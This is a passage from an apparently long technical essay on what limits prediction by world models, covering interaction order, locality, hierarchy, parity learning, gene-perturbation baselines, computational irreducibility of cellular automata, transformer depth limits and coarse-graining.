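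Ordinary computers can also simulate particles that are not strongly entangled, whose joint state is close to a combination of separate states. Without entanglement, two amplitudes per particle are enough, or 128 for 64 particles. In many chains of particles at low energy, entanglement is mostly between close neighbours, so physicists can describe the chain with a series of small matrices called a tensor network. For 100 particles and matrices of 100 by 100, this takes about two million numbers instead of 10³⁰. The method fails when entanglement spreads through the chain, as often happens some time after a disturbance.

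For molecules and solids, chemists use a different approximation called density functional theory. It works with the density of electrons at each point in space, which depends on three coordinates, whereas the full quantum state depends on three coordinates for every electron. This makes calculations with hundreds of atoms routine. One term in the theory has no known exact formula that chemists can compute, and the usual approximations to it can be poor when electrons interact strongly.

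Sandberg and Bostrom gave no estimate of the computing power needed for a quantum simulation of the brain. AI Impacts expects it to be many orders of magnitude above the figure for a molecular simulation, and points out that the result would still be a probability distribution over what the brain might do. It also says that practically all neuroscientists think the brain can be modeled without quantum mechanics. AI Impacts is less sure, and mentions photosynthesis and bird navigation as cases where quantum effects seem to matter in biology. But a quantum effect in one type of molecule would require quantum calculations only for those molecules. A simulator would need a joint quantum state for the whole brain only if entanglement across the brain affected the brain's behavior.

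## Exploitable structure and higher-order interactions

A network can predict states outside its training data if the system's rule is simple enough to recover from that data. An arbitrary rule is too complex to recover this way, but real systems tend to have much simpler rules. Each part mostly affects only a few others, the same law holds in many places, and large structures consist of smaller ones. But some effects depend on many variables at once and do not show up in any smaller group of them, and these are much harder to learn.

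### Interaction order

Suppose a quantity f depends on n parts, each of which is 0 or 1. Whatever the rule, one can write it as

f = h + Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ hᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + Σ hᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ + …

where the sums run over all single parts, all pairs, all triples and so on. The order of a term is the number of variables multiplied in it. The OR of two cells, for example, is x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Each cell adds 1 by itself, and the pairwise term corrects the total when both are 1.

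The full expansion has 2ⁿ coefficients, as many as the table has rows, so it saves space only if most of them are zero. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, argue that physics makes this common. The energy functions from which physicists derive their equations are typically polynomials of degree two to four. For 100 on/off parts, leaving out interactions among three or more parts reduces the number of coefficients from about 10³⁰ to 5,051. Lin and colleagues warn that this simplicity can disappear when some variables are not recorded.

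Most of the remaining pairs may not matter either. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls this the "empty world hypothesis". Most things are only weakly connected with most others, so a tolerable description can leave out nearly all possible interactions. If each of the 100 parts interacts with only four others, there are 200 pairwise coefficients and 301 in total.

### Locality and near-decomposability

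Locality means that things directly affect only what is close to them. In a row of 100 binary cells, an arbitrary rule in which each cell's next value depends on all 100 would need a table of about 10³² entries. In an elementary cellular automaton, each cell depends only on itself and its two neighbours, so the table needs only eight entries per cell, or 800 in total.

Simon described a weaker property, near-decomposability, in which interactions are strong within subsystems and weak between them. His example is a building with perfectly insulating outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the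 building.

Ten rooms of ten cubicles contain 4,950 pairs of cubicles that might exchange heat. A forecast of the next few hours can treat each room separately, which leaves 450 pairs. A forecast of the following days requires only one thermometer per room, which leaves 45 pairs of rooms. Simon cites a proof that in any system whose matrix of interactions has this form, the subsystems are approximately independent in the short run, and in the long run each depends on the others only through aggregates.

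The proof does not show that real systems have such a matrix. Simon admits that vanishingly few of all conceivable systems do, but he thinks such systems are common in nature because they are easier to build. He compares two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One has to start again after every interruption, while the other assembles stable units of ten parts and loses only the unit he is working on. If there is a 1 in 100 chance of interruption as each part is added, Simon estimates that the first takes about 4,000 times as long per watch, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. Evolution should therefore favour systems made of stable subsystems. He also suggests that complex systems without this structure may exist but largely escape human observation and understanding.

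### Symmetry

A system has a symmetry if its rule stays the same under some change, such as a shift in position. If all 100 cells follow the same rule, the 800 entries reduce to eight. A learner given this fact needs very little data, because one recorded step of a random row almost certainly contains all eight neighbourhoods and so determines the next state of all 10³⁰ possible rows.

Lin and colleagues give a similar count for sound. Take 1,000 successive readings of air pressure from a microphone, and suppose that the logarithm of their joint probability is a polynomial of degree two. It has 501,501 coefficients. If only neighbouring readings interact, about 2,000 remain, and if the rule is also the same at all times, three remain. (The last two counts leave out the terms in single readings, which vanish if one measures pressure from its average.)

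Convolutional networks build in both properties. Each unit looks at a small patch of the image, and all units in a layer share the same parameters. Locality seems to contribute more than parameter sharing. In *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) trained five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with and without shared parameters. Both versions did significantly better than networks whose units looked at the whole image.

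Theory is consistent with that one experiment. *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios* (2021) reports that the error in a generic task with d variables falls roughly as P^(−1/d), where P is the number of examples. With 20 variables, halving the error takes about a million times as much data. If the exponent depends instead on the size of local patches, and each patch has three variables, it takes about eight times as much. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), a thesis on such models, finds that locality changes the exponent in this way, whereas symmetry under shifts changes only a constant factor. These results are for kernel regression, which is easier to analyse than a deep network and does not learn its own features.

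### Hierarchical composition

Locality by itself does not explain how a network recognises a face, which depends on pixels far apart. But a face consists of eyes and a mouth, which consist of edges, so a network can combine nearby things at each level. Poggio and colleagues study functions with this structure, such as

f = h₇( h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)) )

This function has eight variables, but each of its seven component functions has only two. Poggio and colleagues prove that a shallow network, with one hidden layer, needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) units to approximate every function of n variables to within an error ε, where m is the number of derivatives the function has, a measure of its smoothness. A deep network with the same tree structure as f needs on the order of (n − 1)ε^(−2/m) units. For eight variables, m = 1 and an error of 0.1, the shallow network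 needs 100 million units and the deep network needs 700, up to constant factors. The proof approximates each two-variable function separately and shows that the errors remain bounded as they pass up the tree.

Lin and colleagues prove a related result for multiplication. A deep network can multiply two numbers at a time, using about four units per product, so it needs about 80 units to multiply 20 numbers together, while a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2²⁰ (about a million).

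These theorems show that a small network with the right parameters exists. They do not show that training will find it. To study training, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, invented an artificial task called the Random Hierarchy Model. It works as follows:

1. Start with a class label, such as "face".
2. Replace it with a group of s symbols, chosen from m groups that all mean the same thing.
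3. Replace each of those symbols in the same way, and repeat for L levels.
4. Show the network only the bottom row and the label.

The replacement rules are random but stay fixed for the whole task. In experiments, deep networks needed about n_c·mᴸ examples, where n_c is the number of classes. With eight classes, three levels and eight symbols per level, each with eight equivalent pairs that can replace it, this formula gives 4,096 examples out of 16.8 million possible inputs. In experiments with two levels, the number of examples shallow networks needed grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs.

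The deep networks succeeded by learning which groups of symbols were equivalent. Once they had enough data, swapping one group for another with the same meaning hardly changed the activations in their later layers. This took about as much data as detecting a correlation between small groups of symbols and the label. Depth alone is not enough, because deep networks trained in a way that prevents them from learning new features needed exponentially many examples, just like the shallow ones.

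*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn the task from approximately mᴸ examples. The proof assumes that the network's structure matches the tree and that the network is trained one layer at a time. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially more examples is still a conjecture, based on experiments and heuristic arguments.

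One condition in Ren and colleagues' explanation is that the final output must correlate with the lower-level parts. Simon's example of a safe shows why this matters. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so blind search takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, it takes about 500 attempts. The correlations in the Random Hierarchy Model serve the same purpose as the clicks, because they let the network learn the bottom level before it has learned anything about the levels above.

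### Parity

Parity is a function without such clicks. Take three switches A, B and C, and a lamp that is on when an odd number of them are on:

| A | B | C | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The lamp is on in two of the four rows where switch A is on, and in two of the four where A is off. It is on in one of the two rows where A and B are both on. The same is true for every other switch and every other pair, so someone must know the settings of all three switches to do better than guessing, and can then predict the lamp perfectly.

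If one writes +1 for off and −1 for on, the rule is simply f = ABC. It has a single term, of order three. With 0 and 1 the same rule becomes

f = A + B + C − 2AB − 2AC − 2BC + 4ABC

which does contain single and pairwise terms. The coefficients of the first version describe effects averaged over all settings of the other switches, while those of the second describe effects when the other switches are off. An experimenter who always starts with everything off would therefore see each switch turn on the lamp. But the third-order term is present in both versions. From the experiments with one and two switches alone, the second formula predicts 3 − 6 = −3 for all three switches on, and the true value is 1.

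A learner usually also has to discover which variables matter. Suppose there are 100 switches, and the parity of three unknown ones determines whether a lamp is on. There are 161,700 possible triples, and each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong ones. After 30 examples, the chance that any wrong triple is left is about 1 in 6,600. The examples are then almost certainly enough to identify the three switches, but finding them may take a lot of computation. Checking every triple is easy, but if ten switches matter, there are 1.7 × 10¹³ possible combinations.

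If the records contain no errors, a program can find the relevant switches quickly. Parities are linear equations in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so the program can solve for the switches by elimination, using about as many examples as there are switches. Random errors in the records make this method fail. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), no known algorithm for the noisy problem avoids a running time of roughly n^k, where n is the number of switches and k is the number that matter. It is a conjecture that no such algorithm exists.

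Neural networks have difficulty learning parities even without noise. Training adjusts the parameters using the gradient, which measures how the average loss changes with each parameter. Different parities are uncorrelated, so whatever a network currently computes can correlate noticeably with only a few of them. The gradient is therefore nearly the same for almost every hidden parity. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) proves that this holds for any network design, so making the network wider or deeper does not help.

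Interactions are harder to learn the higher their order. In a standard model where the learner can only query averages over the data, finding a parity of k out of d variables takes on the order of dᵏ queries, as *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) summarises. With 100 variables, that is about a million queries for a third-order parity and 10²⁰ for a tenth-order one. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) reports experiments in which a variety of networks learned parities of a few bits in a number of steps that also grew roughly as dᵏ. Accuracy stayed flat and then rose suddenly, although the parameters had been improving gradually.

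These results don't prove that a neural network can never learn a high-order parity. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from gradients on individual examples, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that the lower bounds apply most cleanly to training on averaged, noisy gradients. The distribution of the data also matters. If each of the three switches is on only 10 per cent of the time, the lamp correlates strongly with each switch, which gives ordinary training a signal to learn from. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) notes more generally that a suitable choice of inputs can make the gradient informative.

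Parity also shows that hierarchical structure is not enough to make a function learnable. The parity of eight switches is a tree of seven XORs, the same shape as Poggio and colleagues' function, and a small deep network can represent it. It is also a possible instance of the Random Hierarchy Model, in which 00 and 11 both stand for 0, and 01 and 10 both stand for 1. But these rules leave no correlation between the parts and the whole, which almost never happens when the rules are random and there are many symbols. *Position* (2025) restates a theorem that any function a computer can evaluate efficiently is a composition of simple functions with few inputs. That includes parity, so being composed of simple parts cannot distinguish learnable functions from the rest.

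Training becomes much easier when the records include intermediate results. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports experiments with small transformers trained to compute the parity of a row of bits. Trained only on the final answer, they scored 66 per cent on eight bits and 50 per cent, which is chance, on longer rows. When the target at each position was the parity of the bits so far, 15 of 18 training runs reached at least 99.7 per cent, and the other three stayed at chance. This is a reason to train world models on records with short time steps. In the cellular automaton rule 30, for example, a network that saw only rows 100 steps apart would have to learn each cell as a function of 201 cells instead of three.

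### Predicting the effects of gene perturbations

Gene perturbation experiments provide a practical test of how well networks learn interactions. Each experiment raises or lowers the activity of one or more genes in a cell. For a world model, the perturbation is the action, and the state is the activity, or expression, of all the cell's other genes. A human cell has about 20,000 genes, which form 2 × 10⁸ pairs and 1.3 × 10¹² triples. Researchers can test only a tiny fraction of these combinations and would like a model to predict the results for the rest.

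Several groups have built such models. Some are foundation models, large networks trained first on expression data from millions of cells and then adapted to a specific task. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep networks with very simple formulas. Two of the foundation models, scGPT and scFoundation, were presented as able to predict perturbation effects. The other three were designed for different purposes, and the researchers adapted them.

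Their data came from an experiment that had activated 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. That is fewer than one in a million of all pairs. The networks trained on all the single perturbations and 62 of the pairs, and then had to predict the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits. The main competitor was the additive formula

ŷ = y_A + y_B − y₀

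where y_A and y_B are the expression levels after each single perturbation and y₀ is the level in untreated cells, all as logarithms. This formula contains no interactions and uses no data on pairs. Every network had a substantially larger error on the 1,000 most highly expressed genes, and other error measures gave the same overall result.

The researchers then looked for interactions, which they defined as values that differ from the additive prediction by more than noise would explain. They found 5,035 among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, or about 4 per cent. Since so much of the response is additive, a network has to be very accurate before modelling interactions improves its score. Which results count as interactions depends on the scale. If one perturbation doubles a gene's expression and another triples it, adding logarithms predicts a sixfold increase. On the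 original scale, adding the two increases predicts a fourfold increase, so a sixfold result would count as an interaction.

None of the networks was better at finding the interactions than a formula that predicts no change. That formula has some success because it differs strongly from the additive prediction where both single effects are large, and in most real interactions the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the single effects. The networks also predicted mostly this kind of interaction. They rarely predicted that two perturbations would reinforce each other, and it was even rarer for those predictions to be correct. For most genes, three of the foundation models made the same prediction for every perturbation.

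In a second test, the networks predicted the effects of perturbing single genes that had not been perturbed in their training data. No network consistently beat a linear model, or even the average over all perturbations in the training data. The most accurate method was a linear model that described each perturbation with numbers derived from perturbation experiments on another cell line. Numbers derived from pretraining on large collections of cell data gave little benefit over random ones. One would expect this if such collections mainly show which genes vary together, since that does not reveal the effect of changing one of them.

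Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues point out that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, although the developers of the main models had used the same ones. They also asked the developers to check their code. The models had 62 pairs for training, so the study is better evidence about current models and data than about what a network could learn from many more pairs. It did not test interactions among three or more genes.

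### Disputes over baselines and metrics

The earlier claims of success rested partly on weak competitors. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, which introduced one of the deep networks, compared that network in single-gene tests with another network, a formula that predicts no change, and a method that spreads effects linearly through an inferred network of genes. Those tests did not include the average over other perturbations as a competitor.

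Other groups have since confirmed that simple methods are hard to beat. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) of Pfizer report a simple baseline that outperformed the best deep models. On *Systema*, a benchmark with ten datasets and five cell lines, averages from the training data did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations*, which presents a newer model, uses Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' linear model as a baseline.

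Researchers still disagree about what to measure. *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* uses several measures, including correlations over all genes and over the top 20. A correlation over the expression levels of all genes can be high for a model that has learned nothing about perturbations, because most genes barely change. Measuring changes from untreated cells removes this problem, but if perturbed cells have a shared response, such as stress, a model can still score well on every perturbation by predicting the same average change for all of them. Models that score the same on one measure can also differ on another. *GPerturb*, a statistical model that uses no prior biological knowledge, matched GEARS in correlation on pairs of genes, but their predictions sometimes differed on whether a perturbation raised or lowered a gene's expression.

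*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, cites many benchmarks that favour linear baselines and several more recent ones that find measures on which foundation models do better. The review says "the jury is still out" and recommends choosing measures to suit the intended use. A biologist who wants to know which of 1,000 perturbations most reduces a harmful gene's activity needs a correct ranking. The average over past perturbations gives the same prediction for all 1,000, so it cannot rank them, however low its error. A network with a larger error could still rank them well, but its developers would have to test it on perturbations it had not seen and compare it with a linear model that can also produce a ranking.

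## Computational irreducibility: prediction without a shortcut

A learner that has recovered a system's rule exactly still has to work out what the rule leads to. Some systems have a formula for their state at any future step, but for others the only known method is to run every step. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if there is in effect no way to predict its behaviour except by going through almost as many steps of computation as the system itself. He thinks such systems are very common in nature. His argument goes back to *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (Wolfram, 1985), which points out that computers are themselves physical systems. A computer therefore has no general advantage over the systems people use it to predict.

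This argument shows at most that no method can predict every system faster than the system itself runs, so it does not rule out a shortcut for a particular system, such as the cellular automaton rule 30.

### Rules with a shortcut

Rule 158 is an elementary cellular automaton whose rows follow a simple formula when it starts from a single 1. The first five rows after the start are 111, 11101, 1110011, 111011101 and 11100110011. When n is even, row n is 1110 repeated n/2 times, followed by a 1. When n is odd, it is 111 followed by (n − 1)/2 copies of 0011. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that running the rule for n steps takes on the order of n² cell updates, while writing down row n directly takes about n operations.

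Computing a single cell saves even more work. Its value depends only on whether n is even and on the remainder when its position is divided by four, so the last two digits of n and of the position are enough to determine it. Wolfram observes that for repetitive or nested patterns, the work typically grows with the number of digits in the step count, which is 13 for a trillion steps.

The formula for rule 158 works only if the starting row is a single 1, but rule 90 has a shortcut for every starting row. At each step, a cell becomes the XOR of its left and right neighbours. After two steps, it is the XOR of the cells two places away on either side, because the original centre cell enters twice and cancels out. The same cancellation occurs each time the number of steps doubles, so after 1,024 steps each cell is the XOR of the two cells 1,024 places away on either side. A program can therefore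 cover 1,000 steps in six jumps, of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8 steps.

The OR in rule 30 prevents this cancellation, and nobody has found anything to replace the cancellation. In *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) note that Wolfram does not seem to say whether irreducible systems have no shortcut or just no known one. They favour the second reading, which is a much weaker claim.

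### A formal definition

Wolfram's wording must be made more precise before anyone can prove that a system is irreducible. If prediction has to pass through exactly the same states as the system, the requirement is too easy to avoid. A program could swap the 0s and 1s, run the rule altered to match, and swap them back at the end. It would never produce rule 30's earlier rows, but it would save no work.

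Counting steps also causes problems. A table with 32 entries gives the result of two steps of an elementary automaton, and one with about two million entries gives the result of ten, so a definition has to ignore constant factors. The count also depends on the computer. On a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, checking whether a word reads the same backwards takes time proportional to the square of the word's length with one tape, but proportional to the length with two. Finally, the fastest way to produce any single row is a program that prints it, so the definition has to be about programs that work for every n.

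Zwirn and Delahaye begin with simulators, which are programs that take n and write out rows 1 to n in order. Let T(n) be the time the fastest simulator takes, up to a constant factor. They say that another program approximates a simulator if

1. it produces intermediate results r₁, r₂, …, rₙ in order, and
2. one fixed procedure can turn each rᵢ into row i, in a time that is negligible compared with T(n)/n, the average time per step.

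An automaton is irreducible if every program that computes row n for every n approximates a simulator. A program that computes the rows with 0s and 1s exchanged would informally count as an approximation, since each of its rows is easy to convert into the original. A shortcut is a program that computes row n without producing anything easily converted into the earlier rows, even if it takes as long as a simulator.

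Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no program can compute row n of an irreducible automaton faster than the fastest simulator, except by a constant factor. By the definition of irreducibility, any program that computes row n produces r₁ to rₙ on the way. Running the conversion procedure after each of these results turns the program into a simulator, which needs at least the order of T(n) steps. The n conversions take negligible time in total, so the original program also needs at least the order of T(n) steps.

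The condition on conversion time was too strict. For rules like rule 30, the average time per step is proportional to n, which is also how long it takes just to write down row n. Zwirn's *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) therefore allows conversions to take as long as an average step, up to a constant factor. It also distinguishes strongly irreducible functions, which have no shortcut for any n, from irreducible ones, which have none for infinitely many n. For example, if f is strongly irreducible, a function that alternates between the values of f and 1 is irreducible but not strongly irreducible.

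These definitions make irreducibility a precise property, but neither paper proves that any particular system has it. The 2011 paper lists rules 30 and 110 as candidates, along with the decimal digits of 2ⁿ, the factorial n! and the nth prime. The last three are poor candidates. A program can compute 2ⁿ by repeated squaring, which skips most of the smaller powers, and Zwirn himself notes that one can multiply the factors of n! in any order. Mathematicians have known since the 19th century how to count the primes below a given number without listing them all, which lets a program find the nth prime without finding every earlier one. A process that seems to require every step may therefore have a shortcut that is not obvious from its definition.

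### What is proved about rule 110

The strongest results concern rule 110, under which a 0 becomes 1 if its right neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes 0 if both neighbours are 1. It can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. Cook's *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) describes how to write the machine and its tape into a starting row, using a central pattern with an endlessly repeating pattern on each side. The original construction seemed to need exponentially many steps, but Neary and Woods's *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (2006) proved that a polynomial number is enough.

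Rule 110 has no general shortcut as powerful as the one for rule 158, and this can be proved without any unproven assumption. By the time hierarchy theorem, a standard result in computer science, some computations cannot be done much faster than a given time limit. Rule 110 can carry out these computations with only a polynomial slowdown. Suppose a method could predict rule 110 from any starting row, with work that was polynomial in the length of the row's description and the number of digits in the step count. It would then finish some of those computations faster than the theorem allows.

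The argument leaves room for smaller savings because rule 110 is slow at simulating a Turing machine. According to *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), some small machines that work by simulating rule 110 take on the order of t⁴ log² t steps to simulate t steps of a Turing machine. These machines roughly square the number of rule 110 steps, so rule 110 alone needs about t² log t. The argument therefore excludes only methods whose work for t steps of rule 110 grows more slowly than roughly √t, which is far less than the t² updates of direct simulation.

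The prediction problem is to decide, given a starting row, a cell and a number of steps t, whether the cell will be 1 after t steps. It belongs to P, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time polynomial in the length of the input, because a program can run the rule. With one processor per cell, the running time falls from about t² to about t. Neary and Woods' main result concerns whether many processors working in parallel could reduce it much further.

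NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time (log n)ᵏ, where n is the input length and k is fixed. When t is a million steps, log₂ t is about 20, and its cube is only about 8,000. Rule 90 has a fast parallel method of this type because its jumps double in length. Neary and Woods proved that predicting rule 110 is P-complete, meaning that a computation using very little memory can translate every problem in P into this prediction problem. A fast parallel method for rule 110 would therefore give one for every problem in P, making P and NC the same class. Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

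Even if they do differ, P-completeness does not mean that a predictor has to run every step, because a parallel method could still take √t time, or a single processor t^1.5. P-completeness also concerns the hardest starting rows, so it does not determine how hard rule 110 is to predict from a single 1. Zenil and colleagues also point out that complexity classes describe how running time grows with the input, whereas Wolfram's question also applies to a system with one fixed starting state.

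A small change in a system can determine whether its prediction problem is P-complete. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) studies a majority rule in which a cell that has become 1 stays 1. In one dimension, the prediction problem is in NL, a class inside NC, so it can be solved quickly in parallel. Predicting a two-dimensional automaton built from the same type of rule is P-complete, even though the automaton stops changing after a linear number of steps.

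### Physical models and undecidable questions

Some models that physicists use are also P-complete to predict. A lattice gas is a crude model of a fluid, in which particles move along a grid and collide according to simple rules. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* shows that predicting two standard versions is as hard as any problem in P. It also shows that the time a parallel computer needs to predict t steps grows at least as fast as √t, unless another widely believed assumption about parallel computing is false.

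The usual proof builds a logic circuit into the starting state, with moving patterns or particles as signals, so that predicting a site means working out the circuit's output. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* does this for automata in which cells vote with their neighbours. It also cites proofs for random processes, such as particles that diffuse and stick together, where the predictor receives the random choices as part of the input. But a starting state taken from nature is unlikely to contain a carefully arranged circuit, and predicting what follows from it may be much easier.

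Other questions have no time limit, such as Wolfram's question of whether a pattern in an automaton will die out, settle into repetition or grow for ever. Running the automaton answers the question if the pattern dies out, but a pattern that is still growing after a million steps might die out later. Zwirn notes that in the Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, whether a starting pattern will live for ever is undecidable. This means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every pattern, though some patterns are easy. Proofs of such results use Turing's theorem that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

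In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that undecidability can arise in motion with only three degrees of freedom, such as a single particle moving in a suitable three-dimensional force field. The digits of the particle's coordinates act as a Turing machine's tape, and the motion shifts and changes them. Almost any question about the particle's long-term behaviour is then undecidable, even if its starting position and velocity are known exactly. This differs from chaos, where prediction is difficult because small errors in measuring the starting state grow.

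However, Moore's particle needs unlimited precision. A tape of 100 binary cells requires distinguishing positions to about one part in 10³⁰, and the slightest disturbance would erase the later digits. A deterministic system with a finite number of states must eventually repeat a state, so an algorithm can always determine its long-run behaviour by simulating it until it does. For a system of 300 on/off parts, this could take up to 2³⁰⁰ steps, so the question is decidable but the calculation is impractical.

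### Sequential steps in neural networks

A transformer produces each token with a fixed number of layers. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a longer input adds parallel work but no sequential steps. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that this limits what a transformer can compute in one pass. They showed that if it stores its numbers with on the order of log n bits of precision for an input of n tokens, it can solve only problems in TC⁰. These are the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size whose gates test whether enough of their inputs are 1.

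TC⁰ is part of NC. If NC is smaller than P, as researchers believe but have not proved, no single transformer can predict rule 110 in one pass for every starting row and number of steps. The theorem applies to a fixed network given ever longer inputs, so a network with 100 layers can still compute 100 steps by applying the rule once in each layer.

Writing out intermediate results gives the network more sequential steps, because each new token requires another pass that can use the tokens before it. In a 2024 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this helps:

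| Intermediate tokens for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| On the order of log n | At most slightly more |
| On the order of n | Among other things, the result of any finite automaton |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

The results in the last two rows depend on a small change to how the network normalises its activations, and they do not guarantee that training will find suitable parameters. The extra computation can also be large. A network would need on the order of a trillion tokens to write out every row of rule 110 for a million steps.

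An explicit world model has the same advantage when it is rolled out step by step, because it runs its network 100 times to forecast 100 steps ahead. A direct predictor runs its network only once, so if the system has no shortcut, a direct predictor of fixed depth must fail beyond some number of steps.

Many long processes have shortcuts that a shallow network can use. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and changes state each time it reads a symbol, like the frog that jumps between lily pads in Vafa's example. In 2022 Bingbin Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can work out an automaton's state after T symbols with a number of layers that grows only as log T. Each symbol has a small table listing the next state for every present state. A network can combine two successive tables into one of the same size, and it can do this for all the pairs at once, which halves the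 number of tables. For 1,024 symbols, ten rounds leave a single table for the whole sequence.

For some automata, a network with a fixed number of layers can compute the final state however long the sequence is. To find the parity of a row of bits, for example, it can count the 1s instead of updating the parity bit by bit. Liu and colleagues proved that such shortcuts exist for a large class of automata, including one that tracks four cups as someone swaps them around. A fixed-depth shortcut for five cups would imply that the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, which researchers consider unlikely.

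Combining tables does not help with rule 110 in general, because a long row has too many states to list in a table. Rule 90 has just as many states, but the combined effect of 1,024 steps is still a simple formula. A system therefore has a shortcut when the combined effect of many steps has a short description that is easy to find.

Liu and colleagues also trained shallow transformers on a range of automata. The networks usually predicted the states accurately, so they had found shortcuts. But many became unreliable when the sequences were longer or contained a different mix of symbols, so a learned shortcut may work only on data similar to the training data. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can also handle any finite automaton by repeating one block of layers, if the number of repetitions grows as log n. Repeating the block adds sequential steps without adding parameters.

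*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) treats cellular automata as inherently serial problems, where extra parallel processors cannot replace sequential steps. This fits the theorems on rule 110 if P and NC differ. But the paper also concludes that because rule 110 can carry out any computation, finding a cell's value requires simulating each step in sequence, "without shortcuts". This does not follow, because an automaton that can carry out any computation may still be easy to predict from many starting rows, and the proofs do not rule out substantial shortcuts even for the hardest rows.

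### Cost, impossibility and useful forecasts

Proving that a system is irreducible would show that predicting its exact state takes a lot of computation. Prediction would still be possible, because anyone who knows the rule and the starting state can simulate the system. Irreducibility is about the number of steps, not how long they take, so a computer that runs the steps faster than the system does can forecast events before they happen. Wolfram's count of the first billion centre cells of rule 30 shows how far brute-force simulation can go. Simulation becomes impractical when it has to follow too many parts, as in a molecule-by-molecule model of a brain.

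Undecidability makes some predictions impossible in general, but only for questions about an unlimited future. Whether some pattern will ever appear in rule 110 may be undecidable, but the value of a cell after a trillion steps is decidable. Forecasters usually need answers for a fixed date, so undecidability rarely affects them directly.

Both results are compatible with useful predictions about the system. The individual particles in a lattice gas are hard to predict, but their average flow follows the ordinary equations of fluids, which is why physicists use these models. Even rule 110 has some simple regularities. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* identifies a sequence of cells that can appear only in the first 12 steps, so one can predict without running the rule that it will never appear after that.

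Physicists understand why a gas warms up when compressed, and can calculate by how much, although they cannot predict where any one molecule will go. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore set too demanding a standard when they take understanding to mean being able to predict the final state of a process, or at least anticipate it intuitively. They use this standard to speculate that there could be no way to understand consciousness if the process leading to it from neurons is irreducible.

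## Emergent behaviour and coarse-grained prediction

Coarse-graining replaces a detailed state with fewer variables that summarise it. Physicists use it to predict how a gas warms up without following its molecules. It reduces the computation needed for prediction only if the summary variables' next values can be predicted from their current ones. If the next values also depend on details the summary leaves out, the forecaster has to go back to the full system.

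### When a summary follows its own rule

Let f be the rule of the detailed system, C the function that turns a detailed state into a summary, and g a proposed rule for the summaries. The coarse-graining works if every detailed state x satisfies

C(fᵀ(x)) = g(C(x))

where fᵀ stands for T steps of f. The left side evolves the system and then summarises it, while the right side summarises first and then evolves the summary. If the two sides agree for one step of g, they agree for any number of steps.

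Rule 128 is an elementary cellular automaton in which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. Divide a row into pairs, label a pair 1 if both its cells are 1 and 0 otherwise, and let one step for the labels stand for two steps of the automaton. Take the row 00 11 11 11 01 00, with zeros outside it:

- Evolving first gives 00 00 11 00 00 00 after two steps, and the labels of this row are 001000.
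- Summarising first gives the labels 011100, and one step of rule 128 turns these into 001000.

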